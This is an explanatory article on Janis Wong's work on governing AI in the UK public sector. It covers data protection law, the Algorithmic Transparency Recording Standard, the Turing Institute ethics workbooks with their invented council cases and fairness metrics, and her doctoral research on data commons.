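# Janis Wong on governing AI in the UK public sector

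## Who Janis Wong is and how the UK governs public sector AI

Janis Wong specialises in data protection and technology policy at the Law Society of England and Wales, the professional body for solicitors. Wong's main position on AI in government is that public bodies should involve affected people early, and should check and document a system's effects throughout the project. In Wong's view, complying with data protection law is necessary but does not by itself make a use of AI acceptable.

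The Open Data Institute's profile, *Janis Wong*, lists a law degree from the London School of Economics and a computer science degree from the University of St Andrews, where Wong went on to a doctorate. Tristan Henderson and Kirstie Ball supervised it, according to *Janis Wong*, a page kept by the St Andrews research group SACHI. Her thesis proposed a data commons, in which a community jointly sets and applies rules for the use of its data, and the Council of Europe gave it an award for the best data protection thesis. Wong took the existing law as given and looked for what else people would need to protect themselves, an approach much like that of her later argument about AI.

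During her doctorate, she spent 2020–21 as a research fellow at the Open Data Institute, working on the ethics and governance of data from online learning. She then joined the ethics theme of the public policy programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Her speaker profile for the Scottish AI Summit describes a project that involved children in the development of AI. She also worked on AI ethics training for civil servants.

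Janis Wong leads on data protection, cybersecurity and AI policy at the Law Society, according to London Tech Week's *Janis Wong*. In December 2025 she gave evidence in that role to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published the transcript as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). The Law Society's *AI and lawtech* page named her as its contact on AI policy in January 2026, and her own website, *Janis Wong*, listed her Law Society post in March 2026.

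### The law that applies

The UK has no general statute on AI. The Labour MP Allison Gardner wrote in August 2026 that the country "lacks an overarching legal structure" for it, two years after her party's manifesto promised legislation. She was writing in a foreword to Mackenzie-Gray Scott's *AI and the Public Sector* (2026), a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group.

The UK instead relies on existing regulators, each dealing with AI within its own remit. At least 13 of them have some responsibility for AI and none works solely on it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE who gave evidence alongside Wong, saw merit in this arrangement because regulators that know their sector can concentrate on its risks. But the arrangement leaves gaps. Lefley told the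 Joint Committee on Human Rights that the 43 territorial police forces can each deploy AI differently, with differing standards of accuracy and no central capacity to test tools on police data.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights favoured new legislation. Its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused", with nobody co-ordinating the regulators. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. A month later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, Narayan (2026), said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," a promise that does not commit ministers to a particular bill.

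So for now a public body works mostly under general law. For example, a council might buy a tool that ranks housing benefit claims so that staff check the most doubtful ones first. A claimant's name, rent, income and postcode, and the risk score the tool gives the claim, are all personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. The claimant is the data subject, the person the data is about. Under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, the council needs a lawful ground for using the data. It must also tell claimants what it uses their data for, and keep it accurate and secure.

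The council has to complete a data protection impact assessment before it uses data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This is a written account of what the council plans to do with the data, whether it needs to, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how the council will reduce those risks. A tool that scores benefit claimants would normally need one.

The strictest rules concern automated decision-making, which means making decisions about people by automated processing. They would apply to the council if the tool suspended payment on the highest-scoring claims with no official meaningfully involved. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that people subject to significant decisions of this sort have had specific safeguards since 5 February 2026. They can get information about the decision, make representations, have a human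 intervene and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if an officer reads the file and actually makes the decision, even if the score had a large influence on the outcome.

That is a big gap, because a tool that advises an official can do as much harm as one that acts alone. Lefley pointed out to the committee that a person whose case involved both AI and a human has no equivalent right to know about the AI, and people cannot complain about something they don't know about. Speaking for the Law Society at the same hearing, Wong said that data protection "alone certainly does not prevent unethical use", particularly where people may not know that a system is in use.

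Other laws partly cover the council's use of the tool. The public sector equality duty, in the Equality Act 2010, requires the council to give proper thought to eliminating discrimination, so it should check whether its tool puts disabled claimants, for example, at the top of the list more often than others. The Human Rights Act 1998 bars it from acting incompatibly with rights such as respect for private life. Public law, the rules that courts apply to official decisions, requires a decision about an individual to be based on that individual's circumstances, which Lefley called a core principle. A statistical tool fits poorly with this principle because it generalises from groups.

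Public law may also require officials to check the quality of the tool itself. In the 1976 *Tameside* case, about a council that wanted to keep its grammar schools, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq argues that the same duty should apply to an official who relies on an AI recommendation. The official would then have to make reasonable inquiries about the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and a council could not simply take the vendor's word that its ranking worked.

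The duty is a weak basis for a lawsuit, though. Courts mostly let the authority decide how far to inquire, and they intervene only where no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, questions whether that test is sufficient for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about that system. Under either approach, someone has to bring a case. Lefley knew of only one, on police use of facial recognition, and she attributed the lack of others to the time and cost of judicial review, the court procedure for challenging a public body.

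Guidance supplies much of the practical detail but has no legal force. The government's AI Playbook advises departments on using AI responsibly. According to *Government Departments*, a minister's answer to Parliament (Clark, 2025), the Playbook emphasises human validation of high-risk decisions and channels for users to report problems. The eight Turing workbooks on AI ethics for public sector teams, which Wong wrote with colleagues, are also non-binding guidance.

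### The transparency standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) began as guidance and is now close to a rule. It is a standard form, with a public repository on GOV.UK, on which public bodies set out what algorithmic tools they use and why. The government published it in November 2021. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents it as a response to controversies such as the one over the algorithm that estimated school grades in 2020, when pupils could not sit their exams.

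A record describes a tool's purpose, how it works and how it affects decisions about citizens. It also covers the data and underlying technology, how the public body manages risks and the role of trained staff, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*. Ministers rely heavily on these records. Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer in the House of Lords, called them the primary mechanism for telling the public how AI systems use their data. But a record describes a tool in general, so someone whose benefit claim has stalled will not learn from it whether the tool selected that claim.

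The government made the ATRS mandatory for central government in 2024. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) applies the requirement to ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and to arm's-length bodies (such as executive agencies) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. The requirement covers tools that significantly influence a decision with public effect or interact directly with the public. These tools include statistical models as well as AI.

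The requirement does not cover councils. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, the government only encourages the wider public sector to publish records, though it intends to extend the requirement over time. The council with the benefits tool could therefore use it without publishing a record. Some councils publish anyway, including Bristol and Camden, which are both listed in the official repository, *Algorithmic transparency records*. Even a body that publishes may withhold information that could endanger health and safety, prejudice law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people to game a process. The last exemption could easily apply to a tool for spotting doubtful claims.

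The government enforces the ATRS through funding. Murray (2026), then the minister of state responsible, confirmed in *Government Departments*, a written answer from February 2026, that the ATRS is a policy mandate and not a legal requirement. He wrote that teams seeking funds for a tool within its scope must commit to publishing a record before they receive the money. The published instructions are less strict. Only projects rated as high-risk or important in the spending process, or marked for closer control, are asked for an explanation, and a team that answers "no" does not face automatic rejection.

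The pressure has still had some effect. According to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the repository held 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months. By April 2026 it held 125. The government also aimed to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the in-scope tools it had identified in departments as of March that year, and the OECD article reports that it met that target.

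How good that is depends on how many tools there are, and nobody has the figure. Murray acknowledged that no single mandated mechanism counts every AI tool in use across government. The target left out arm's-length bodies, tools introduced after March 2025 and any that departments had failed to identify. Louise Hooper, a barrister who gave evidence with Wong and Lefley, told the committee in December 2025 that departments were not using the standard properly and that some algorithms were missing from it. She spoke two weeks before the deadline, so part of her complaint may be out of date. Hooper wanted to write the ATRS into statute, and Lefley wanted to make it compulsory for every public body. As of late 2026, it remains mandatory only for central government. The number of records is growing, but the compliance rate is unknown.

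It is also uncertain how much published records increase people's understanding of government algorithms and their trust in them. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* page reports that officials examined this in March 2026.

### Whose view a document carries

Wong's website presents the Turing workbooks, the parliamentary evidence and the SAFE-D ethics framework for the Ministry of Justice side by side as her work. Some of these are rather better evidence of her personal views than others.

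The workbooks and the SAFE-D framework came out of an institute. Wong put her name to them, so they are some evidence of her views, but a reader cannot tell which sentences she wrote or would have put differently. Her research sets out the argument in the most detail and with the fewest institutional constraints. The thesis is her own, but some of the published papers have co-authors, including her two supervisors, so "Wong argues" can refer to an argument made by a small team.

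Wong's testimony needs the most care because she was speaking for her employer, the Law Society, which represents solicitors. She made this clear with phrases such as "At the Law Society, we also believe". The Law Society's policies include a "balanced approach" to AI regulation and the view that existing professional rules are no barrier to AI development. Wong handles those policies as their named contact, but she may not agree with every line. The transcript is also uncorrected, meaning the witnesses had no chance to fix errors before it was published, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording of a spoken answer. A claim that appears only in the testimony is best credited to the Law Society, but there is good reason to credit it to Wong if she had already argued it in her research.

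## Guidance written with colleagues for civil servants

Wong and twelve other named authors wrote three workbooks that turn early involvement and repeated checks into tasks for a project team. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2023), by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, sets out what officials should do before they build or buy an AI system. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2023) covers the checks that follow, and *AI Fairness in Practice* (2023) covers discrimination. "Sustainability" here mostly means that a system remains good for the people it affects, though it also covers effects on the planet.

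Wong worked on only part of the series, which expands official guidance that the Turing and two government bodies published in 2019, before she joined. The opening volume, *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2023), has eleven authors, including Leslie and Rincón but not Wong. She both co-wrote and peer-reviewed the fairness workbook, so she is probably most closely linked with that one.

The workbooks are for civil servants, some of whom act as "AI Ethics Champions" and run workshops for their colleagues. Each workbook explains a method and then gives participants invented cases to try it on. Both sustainability workbooks follow the same case, in which a council needs sites for new homes.

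### Deciding whom to involve, and how far

Leslie and colleagues doubt that any fixed list of ethical values would satisfy everyone in a diverse society, so they start from four kinds of harm that AI can do and pair each with a value, drawing on bioethics and human rights. Respect for the dignity of individuals addresses the risk that people lose control over their own lives. Connect, which means dealing with each other openly and inclusively, addresses the loss of human contact. Care for everyone's wellbeing addresses bad or dangerous results, and Protect, which covers justice and the public interest, addresses discrimination. They call these the SUM Values because the values are meant to support, underwrite and motivate responsible innovation.

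A single system can go against all four values. Suppose psychiatrists use AI to analyse how their patients speak. A patient may not want a machine to do that (Respect), and its presence may spoil the conversation with the psychiatrist (Connect). If the training data is poor, the system may make harmful mistakes (Care), and if the data left out some groups, those groups may suffer most of the mistakes (Protect). The values give the psychiatrists a checklist and some shared vocabulary for debating whether to go ahead, but they don't determine the answer.

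The council in the planning case wants 10,000 new homes in ten years, half of them affordable. Its officers now take up to ten months to choose from the sites that developers, landowners and estate agents put forward, and then up to three months on each planning application. Residents can object at both stages. The council suggests a model that would classify every site in the area as suitable or unsuitable. Officers would check the suitable ones and put them to a three-month public consultation. After that, a developer would get an answer within two working weeks, and residents could no longer object to individual applications.

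The team first writes down what the system is for, who will build it, what data it needs and how much control people will have over its output. Here, the model would learn from 1,300 local sites, half of them already approved for housing and half not. The plan labels the second half "unsuitable", but a site could be in that group only because no developer had ever proposed it. This makes the labels awkward for training a model meant to find sites the old process missed.

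Next, the team lists the people the project may affect. It notes which have characteristics that equality law protects, and which are vulnerable for other reasons, such as homelessness. Then it goes through the four values and records what each person might gain or lose. Hayley, who lives in an overcrowded flat with her husband and three children, might get a bigger home sooner, but perhaps a long way from her son's specialist school. Ali, 17, helps run a community garden that the model could select as a site for flats. Terry rents a room and worries that new development will push rents up further. Tom owns commercial property and would like to sell some of it. The team gives priority to people with a lot at stake, urgent claims or power over the result. The team writes all this up in a Project Summary Report, which starts as desk research inside the organisation.

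The team then has to examine its own "positionality", social scientists' term for how people's background and social position affect what they notice. Members consider their personal characteristics, education and work, economic history and place in the organisation's hierarchy. They write down where these help or limit their understanding of the people affected, and which viewpoints are missing. The planning team has obvious gaps, since its lead officer and data scientist both live in other boroughs. Its product manager proposed the project and has long wanted to move into AI work, so he has a personal reason to want it to go ahead.

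This exercise could easily become crude. The facilitators' notes sort people into advantaged and disadvantaged groups by religion, ethnicity, national origin and so on. Tom, a Black man from France, would count as disadvantaged on two of those measures, but he stands to make money from the plan. The authors partly allow for this, since they also consider wealth and education and list no likely harm to Tom. They also point out that a diverse team achieves little if the members from marginalised groups are all junior and nobody listens to them.

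After considering the risks and its own blind spots, the team decides how much power to give the people affected. Leslie and colleagues offer four levels, adapted from a Local Government Association workbook for councillors.

| Level | What affected people can do | What happens to the impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Learn about decisions | The team publishes it |
| Consult | Comment on topics the team has chosen | The team considers comments for later assessments |
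| Partner | Help to set the agenda and make decisions | The team and the public jointly decide whether the project is justifiable |
| Empower | Gather evidence and take decisions themselves | The public carries out its own assessment and decides |

The team should choose a higher level of public involvement when the risk is greater or when it has little in common with the people affected, and then choose a method that suits that level. Newsletters are enough to inform people, and teams can use surveys to consult them, but partnership needs something like focus groups. A citizens' jury, in which 12 to 24 local people deliberate for two to seven days, can give the public real control. The team also has to consider who could not attend without childcare, transport or payment.

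Wong and colleagues warn that engagement can turn into public relations for a decision already made. To prevent this, they ask the team to state at the outset what it wants from engagement and how far people can influence the result. If the team lacks the money or time for the level of engagement that the risks call for, it has to explain its compromise in writing.

In the planning case, the team votes on a level of engagement with residents and recommends it to the council, which makes the decision. If the participants recommend only informing or consulting residents, the script has the fictional council overrule them and choose partnership, though a real council might well be satisfied with only informing residents.

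Wong has also worked on engagement outside training, through the project in Scotland that involved children in developing AI. Children are an important test of this method because, like Ali, they are affected by public decisions but cannot vote.

### Repeating the assessment

The stakeholder impact assessment is a set of questions that the team answers in writing when it designs the system, again after training and testing the model, and at intervals after launch. Each part has spaces for the date, the team members involved and the outsiders they consulted. Leslie and colleagues intend it to supplement the data protection and equality assessments, which they think cover only some of the possible effects. The planning case supports this view. A model that sorts plots of land may use very little personal data, so the team could complete a data protection assessment without difficulty and Ali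 could still lose his garden.

At the design stage, the team has to justify using AI at all, given the tools, data and staff it already has. It then examines the target variable, which is the result the model will predict or classify. In the planning case this is "suitability", which sounds harmless but would bring near-automatic approval for building. The team also considers effects on privacy, free expression, equal treatment, public participation and future generations, among other things. It adds questions specific to the project and updates the summary report.

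Some of the answers will conflict. Faster approvals would help people who need homes, but they would also remove the meetings in which residents and officials get to know and trust each other. Leslie and colleagues suggest comparing the consequences, which might favour speed, and also asking whether a principle, such as residents' right to a say, rules the plan out whatever its benefits. They do not claim that this produces an answer, but they want the team to reason it through with the people affected and to watch for confident and well-educated people taking over the discussion.

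Workshop participants then vote on whether to develop the model. Whatever the result, the council goes ahead, but with major changes. It restores the consultation with neighbours, has officers review each application, and starts the model in one small area, expanding it only after further assessments.

At the development stage, the trained model picks out too few sites because it accepts only those with little green or public space. To solve this, the team removes green space from the factors the model uses. It also adds commercial buildings to reflect a new planning policy. Its tests give acceptable results. In the written assessment, the team records both changes, names local business owners as a group that now needs more attention and promises to monitor any problems. It does not give the same attention to people who use the green spaces, even though it is carrying out this assessment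 through a citizens' jury.

After launch, a developer applies to build on Ali's garden. Terry complains that newcomers are pricing out local people. Katherine, who is 73, gets an adapted home but finds that the only leisure centre nearby closed the year before. The model was still using old data about local services.

The team must now choose between updating the model and withdrawing it. An update puts green space back into the model and adds current data. Residents like the slower pace of building, and the council still meets its housing target, but complaints about rents and the loss of business premises continue. If the team withdraws the model, the council consults residents on what "affordable" should mean and which sites to protect, but housebuilding falls back to its old rate and the council may miss its target.

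The paperwork records the decision and the reason for it, so anyone can look up why the model selected the garden. But it did not prevent the decision. The team changed the model between two assessments and documented the change afterwards. A rule requiring agreement before certain changes would have protected Ali better than a promise to monitor.

The case is a good argument for repeating the assessment. The team foresaw rising rents from the start, but it dropped green space from the model only after the first assessment, and the leisure centre's closure made the data out of date. Leslie and colleagues give a subtler example from children's social care. A parent's time in foster care may help predict whether a child is at risk, but only because care has served children badly in the past. If reforms improve foster care, the old pattern weakens, and a model trained on it will wrongly flag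 families that the reforms have helped.

Throughout, the project team writes the reports and assessments, and the council decides whether to proceed. At the design stage, the team also checks that its governance plan still correctly shows who is responsible for what. This helps an investigator find the right official, but it gives Ali no right to make that official answer him.

### What counts as fair

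In the fairness workbook, Leslie and colleagues set a minimum standard, which is that a system should do no discriminatory harm. They then divide fairness into six kinds, according to where things can go wrong:

- Data fairness: the data is accurate, up to date and representative of the people concerned.
- Application fairness: the purpose of the project is itself just and acceptable to those it affects.
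- Design and development fairness: the target and the factors in the model do not build in discrimination.
- Metric-based fairness: the team has chosen a lawful and justifiable statistical measure of fairness.
- Implementation fairness: trained staff use the system with its limits in mind and consider each person's circumstances.
- Ecosystem fairness: the wider economy and institutions do not steer AI towards entrenching disadvantage.

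Only one of the six is statistical, and this is deliberate. The authors describe a hospital model, based on a real study, that was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Its designers used past spending on each patient as a proxy for need. Hospitals had spent less on patients from ethnic minorities because those patients had faced more barriers to treatment, so the model gave them lower scores than equally ill patients from the majority. The designers made the mistake when they chose the target, before anyone had tested the model for fairness.

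When a team reaches the statistics, it finds several reasonable definitions of fairness. Demographic parity means each group gets a given result at the same rate. Equalised odds means the system has the same rates of correct and false alarms in each group. Positive predictive value parity means an alarm is equally likely to be correct in every group. Other definitions compare individuals. For example, a decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group.

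Leslie and colleagues warn that these can clash. The council tool that ranks housing benefit claims for checking can illustrate this, using invented figures. Suppose the tool flags 80% of the claims that contain errors and 10% of the correct ones in each of two groups of claimants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims with errors | 200 | 100 |
| Claims with errors that the tool flags | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
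| Correct claims that the tool flags | 80 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| All flagged claims | 240 | 170 |
| Share of flagged claims that contain errors | 67% | 47% |

The tool meets equalised odds. It fails demographic parity because it flags 24% of group A and 17% of group B. It also fails on predictive value, since its flags are correct two-thirds of the time for group A but less than half the time for group B.

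The council could try to fix this by making flags as reliable for group B as for group A. To do that and still catch 80 errors, the tool could wrongly flag only 40 of group B's 900 correct claims, or about 4%. But then people with correct claims would be more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, and the tool would no longer have equalised odds.

Better programming will not remove the conflict. Suppose a share *p* of a group's claims contain errors, and the tool flags a share *r* of those claims and a share *f* of the correct ones. The chance that a flag is right is then *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). If *r* and *f* are above zero and the same for both groups but *p* differs, this chance also differs. To avoid that, the council would have to find groups whose claims contain errors equally often, or a tool that never flags a correct claim.

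So somebody has to choose. A claimant who filled in the form correctly will care most about the risk of a false flag, while an officer deciding how far to trust a flag will care more about how often flags are right. The council should also question the figures in the second row. If its staff used to check group A more closely, they would have found more errors there, whatever the true rate. Leslie and colleagues caution that when biased human judgments like these are used as the truth, a model reproduces them.

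The authors want the team to publish a Fairness Position Statement that explains in plain language, to everyone affected, which definition of fairness it has used and why. A council that does not have to publish an ATRS record could still publish one of these statements. The team also keeps a bias self-assessment, which lists the biases that could enter at each stage and what the team will do about them. It updates this after every stakeholder impact assessment.

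Even a sensible, well-explained fairness measure can be applied to the wrong groups. In another of the workbook's cases, developers train a tool to help GPs diagnose skin conditions and make sure that it performs equally well across ethnic groups. Hospitals then try it on patients and find that it often misdiagnoses those with dark skin. The average result for Black patients had hidden the tool's worse performance for those with darker skin. The developers add more images of dark skin and start to measure fairness by skin type. Public bodies also often lack reliable data on protected characteristics, which makes such comparisons difficult.

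### From the workbooks to the Ministry of Justice

The workbook series covers sustainability, technical safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship, and the authors call the matching principles SSAFE-D. Without the initial for technical safety, this becomes SAFE-D, the name of the principles behind the Ministry of Justice's AI and data science ethics framework of June 2025. The ministry already knew the Turing's approach because it had helped test the exercises and review the content of both sustainability workbooks. The framework appears on Wong's website, which is good evidence that she contributed to it, but not that she led it.

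### Would officials use it?

No public body has to follow the workbooks, and a reluctant one can follow the method and still limit how much it involves affected people. The project team rates the risk of its own project, and a low rating justifies less engagement. The team can also cite a tight budget, provided it records this. Leslie and colleagues say that involving affected people should be a significant consideration whatever the likely impact, but they provide no outside check on the team's judgement, even though the team often has the most to gain from a low rating.

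The law fills part of this gap. The Equality and Human Rights Commission explains, in a passage it wrote for the fairness workbook, that the public sector equality duty continues after a system goes live, so a public body must also monitor the system's actual effects on people with protected characteristics. The duty also covers contractors that develop or use AI to carry out a public function. A team that did its impact assessments properly would already have much of the evidence to show compliance. But the duty would not help Terry much, because low income is not a protected characteristic.

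Time is a more ordinary obstacle. The five exercises in Part One of the sustainability workbook take almost three hours, and they are only practice on an invented case. A real project would need research, several rounds of assessment and perhaps a citizens' jury, which is a lot to ask of a small council buying a ready-made tool. The guidance allows for a proportionate approach, so a low-stakes system that does not directly affect people's lives or use sensitive data may need much less. This is sensible, but it again raises the problem of who decides what is low-stakes.

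Officials have also told the Government Digital Service that there is too much guidance and that it is hard to navigate. The eight workbooks, each with separate editions for facilitators and participants, probably did not help. The government's Data and AI Ethics Framework of December 2025 could make the guidance easier to navigate if officials use it as the starting point for finding the rest, but otherwise it will only add to their reading.

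There is some evidence that public bodies take the workbooks seriously. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, helped to test the fairness exercises, and the Ministry of Justice helped to test those on sustainability. Speakers from the equality regulator and the Local Government Association joined the launch panel, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Report of the Launch of the AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024). This suggests that officials can work through the material and that regulators find it respectable. The planning case cannot show whether the material leads to better decisions, because its council and consequences are fictional. A better test would compare real projects that used the method with similar ones that did not, and look at what changed for the people affected.

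## Research on data protection as a collective matter

The workbooks let a project team decide how much say affected people get. In her earlier doctoral research, Wong asked what people whose data an organisation holds could do if they acted together. She proposed a data commons, in which those people set the rules themselves. Her thesis, *Co-creating Data Protection Solutions Through A Commons* (2022), gives the fullest account.

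Nearly all of this research is about personal data in general. Its main examples come from social media, health records and universities. Applying it to government AI is mostly an inference.

### Why individual rights fall short

Under the GDPR, the EU regulation that the UK carried over into its own law, people can ask an organisation for a copy of their data, have some of it erased or move it elsewhere. The organisation normally has a month to respond. But these rights only help people who know about them, can work out who holds their data and have time to pursue them. Wong calls this "responsibilisation", the shift of responsibility for protecting personal data from the organisation that uses it to the person it is about.

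Wong cites research in which only 15% of EU citizens felt completely in control of their data. Software meant to help can add to the work, because people have to check whether it is trustworthy. Some tools also charge people to exercise a right that is free by law.

Even a careful person's privacy depends on what other people disclose. About 270,000 people installed the quiz app that supplied data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, but the app also collected information about their friends. Facebook believed that up to 87 million profiles may have been improperly shared. In New Zealand, ten people installed the app, and Facebook estimated that it affected 63,724 people, most of whom never had a chance to refuse.

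Wong's public sector example is the NHS. In 2013, NHS England announced care.data, a programme to extract patients' records from GP practices and link them with hospital records. It suspended the programme in 2014 after failing to explain the benefits, restarted it briefly in 2015 and dropped it in 2016, when official reviews called for stronger consent and opt-out arrangements. A similar scheme followed in 2021. Doctors and privacy campaigners objected, and more than 1.3 million people had opted out by June. The scheme was still on hold when Wong finished her thesis.

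Wong concludes that collective action stopped these programmes, and that individual patients would have struggled even to understand what the NHS planned to do. That seems right, but the action came largely from doctors' organisations and official watchdogs, which already had expertise and access to ministers, and the 1.3 million opt-outs were individual choices. The case shows that individual rights can have a large effect when somebody organises their use, but not that patients could organise this themselves.

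Others have proposed new bodies such as data trusts, in which trustees manage data for the benefit of the people it concerns. Wong and Henderson (2020), in *Co-Creating Autonomy*, object that trustees make decisions on people's behalf rather than with them. A data cooperative gives its members more control, but Wong points out that it usually needs contracts or a registered company, and that members may find it hard to depart from the group's aims. She wanted something that people could set up inside an existing institution without creating a new legal body.

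### How the commons would work

The idea comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. Such resources are easy to overuse and hard to keep people out of. She found that the arrangements that lasted had clear boundaries and let most of the people who had to follow the rules help change them. Members monitored each other, punished violations in proportion to their seriousness and had a cheap way to settle disputes.

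Wong applies this to personal data that an organisation uses for a particular purpose, together with everything people know about how it uses that data. Members do not have to show each other their data. They mainly pool information, experience and advice.

Her worked example is a university that wants to record online tutorials. Students are a good test because, like people who use public services, they can seldom refuse the system. A student who rejects the university's software may lose access to classes. The commons would work roughly as follows:

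1. The students in the tutorial are the members. Staff, outside experts and the university's data protection officer can contribute information, but the students' preferences come first.
2. The commons collects the university's recording policy, the relevant law and other students' experiences in one place, so that each student does not have to look for them.
3. Each student decides what they want. A short quiz asks, for example, whether they would avoid certain topics if the session were recorded, and suggests whether to consider opting out.
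4. The students vote anonymously before the tutorial. The university records it only if everyone agrees.
5. A student who wants to go further can use an email template to send a rights request to the data protection officer.
6. Students can return later to change their preferences or report how the university responded.

The university still keeps the recordings, has a legal duty to protect them and has to answer requests. Ostrom's cases are very different. Villagers who share an irrigation channel, for example, can see who is taking too much water and may be able to stop them, but students can't see what happens to a recording on the university's servers, let alone on Microsoft's.

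Wong is more ambitious in a hypothetical case about the 2014 democracy protests in Hong Kong, where she says decisions by members of the commons may override a platform's own policies. A protester could let researchers keep posts containing "Umbrella Movement" but ask them to remove those about independence. The commons would pass the request on to the researchers and could exclude any who ignored a valid deletion request. But exclusion only works on people who want something from the commons, such as future data. A university or government department that already has the data can ignore the members' wishes unless the law or its own promises bind it.

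The law also limits how far an organisation can exercise people's rights on their behalf. Wong and Henderson doubt that a data trust could easily take over people's rights to access, move or erase their data. The student commons avoids this problem by helping students make their own requests. But "collective exercise" of rights then means coordinated individual requests, which the university can still deal with one at a time.

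The commons may also only move the burden from the individual to the group. Members still have to read, discuss and vote, while the organisation keeps collecting data. Wong accepts part of this. She writes that a commons is not a universal solution and cannot challenge the wider economic and technical systems behind mass data collection. But she thinks sharing the work makes it lighter, and that organisations can prevent some harms if they learn what people want before they collect anything.

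### What people who had built a commons said

To find out whether this was practical, Wong interviewed nine people who had worked on six European commons projects. She focused on projects about cities and their data, since these had given some thought to privacy. She asked what problems they had faced, how they had dealt with them and what they would do differently.

Political and institutional obstacles came up most often, ahead of data protection and money. The projects had usually treated data protection as giving people control over their data. They had done much less to tell people about their legal rights or help them use those rights against an organisation. One interviewee called the data commons "an idea that is hard to realise". Another said that their team had taken shortcuts to get a demonstration ready and left privacy problems for later.

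The interviewees also raised the problem of conflict within the group. One warned that relationships change when a small project grows and there is money to be made, which can threaten the group's cohesion. Wong describes a similar difficulty in the Bristol Approach, a project in which residents used sensors to collect data about their city. It got people to discuss problems and act on them, but there were tensions over who could take part.

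Wong's response was to involve people early and be open about the purpose of the commons. She wrote questions for policymakers about choosing a problem, doing the research, and building and maintaining the commons. Some of these, such as what people have already tried, are hard to answer without asking the people concerned. The approach is similar to that of the Turing workbooks, though here the aim is to give people something they can use themselves.

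The interviews help explain why a commons is hard to build, but they are weak evidence that one protects anyone. Wong chose projects that already described themselves as commons and interviewed the people who developed them. Residents who had ignored the projects or dropped out might have given a less favourable account.

### Testing it on students

Wong then built the student commons as an application for Microsoft Teams, which her university used for online classes. Between April and October 2021, she tested it on 34 students at UK universities. Only eight had read their university's policy on recording tutorials, and 22 did not know how Teams used their data.

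She asked the students to imagine that they were about to attend a tutorial on social media research, which would require them to reveal some personal information. She then randomly assigned them to two groups. The control group saw only the vote on recording and had two minutes to decide. The other group had ten minutes and could also use the quiz, the answers to common questions and an anonymous forum. Both groups then completed a survey.

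Most students in both groups agreed to the recording. Several did so because it would help disabled students or others who needed to watch the session later. Of the 17 students in the commons group, 14 agreed at least somewhat that they would use the tool to protect their data better. They also said which parts had helped them to decide:

| Part of the commons | Students who found it useful |
|---|---|
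| Information on the university's recording of tutorials | 13 |
| Answers to common questions | 13 |
| Data protection law | 12 |
| How to exercise legal rights | 12 |
| Consent quiz | 10 |
| Vote on recording | 9 |
| Anonymous forum | 8 |

Wong takes this as support for the commons, since students wanted to know what protection they had and what they could do if something went wrong. But a university could put the most popular parts on a good help page. The forum and the vote, where students dealt with each other, came last. The results are stronger evidence for pooling information than for making decisions together.

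The forum affected some people. One student did not want the session recorded but was swayed by anonymous posts about classmates who might need the recording, for example because of chronic illness. This could be solidarity or peer pressure. The voting rule sharpens the conflict because a single refusal stops the recording for everyone. It protects the student with the most to fear from being recorded, possibly at the expense of one too ill to attend. Anonymity makes it easier to refuse but doesn't settle whose interest should prevail.

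Wong also asked which topics students would avoid in a recorded class. The median number of topics was three in the commons group and six in the control group, and political opinions were among those most often avoided. She suggests that students who understood how the university used their data felt more comfortable speaking. This is plausible, but the groups were small, and one had five times as long to think. Students who feel more comfortable are also not necessarily safer, and reassuring them could do harm if the university's practices were poor.

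Recruitment was difficult. Of 175 people who completed the first survey, only 34 went on to the test, and Wong thinks those who did were probably more concerned about privacy than most. She had hoped to run the sessions in groups, like real tutorials, but 28 students took part alone and the other six in pairs, so the study hardly tested collective action. The tutorial was also hypothetical, so no university had to cancel a recording or respond to a request.

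Wong published a journal article on this work with Lea Racine and her two supervisors. *Online Learning as a Commons* (2023) presents the commons as a way to support students' choices about their data, given that the GDPR may not remove the imbalance of power between students and universities. Wong did not expect students to solve the problem alone. In a report for the Open Data Institute, she asked how universities could better manage, protect and govern data from online learning.

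### From students to benefit claimants

The thesis comes closest to AI in its discussion of software that monitors students during online exams. One student used the right of access to see what such a system had recorded. It had repeatedly flagged noise or the student looking away from the screen, and many of these flags were false alarms. The individual right worked well here, but it revealed the errors in only one person's record.

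A commons could help show whether errors like these form a pattern. Suppose people whose housing benefit had stalled joined a group run by a local advice charity. Each could ask the council for their own data, including any risk score, and the group could compare the answers. They might find that the tool had flagged most of them for the same harmless reason, such as a recent change of address. The comparison would not give the tool's overall error rate, since people with problems are most likely to join, but it could give a regulator or a lawyer somewhere to start.

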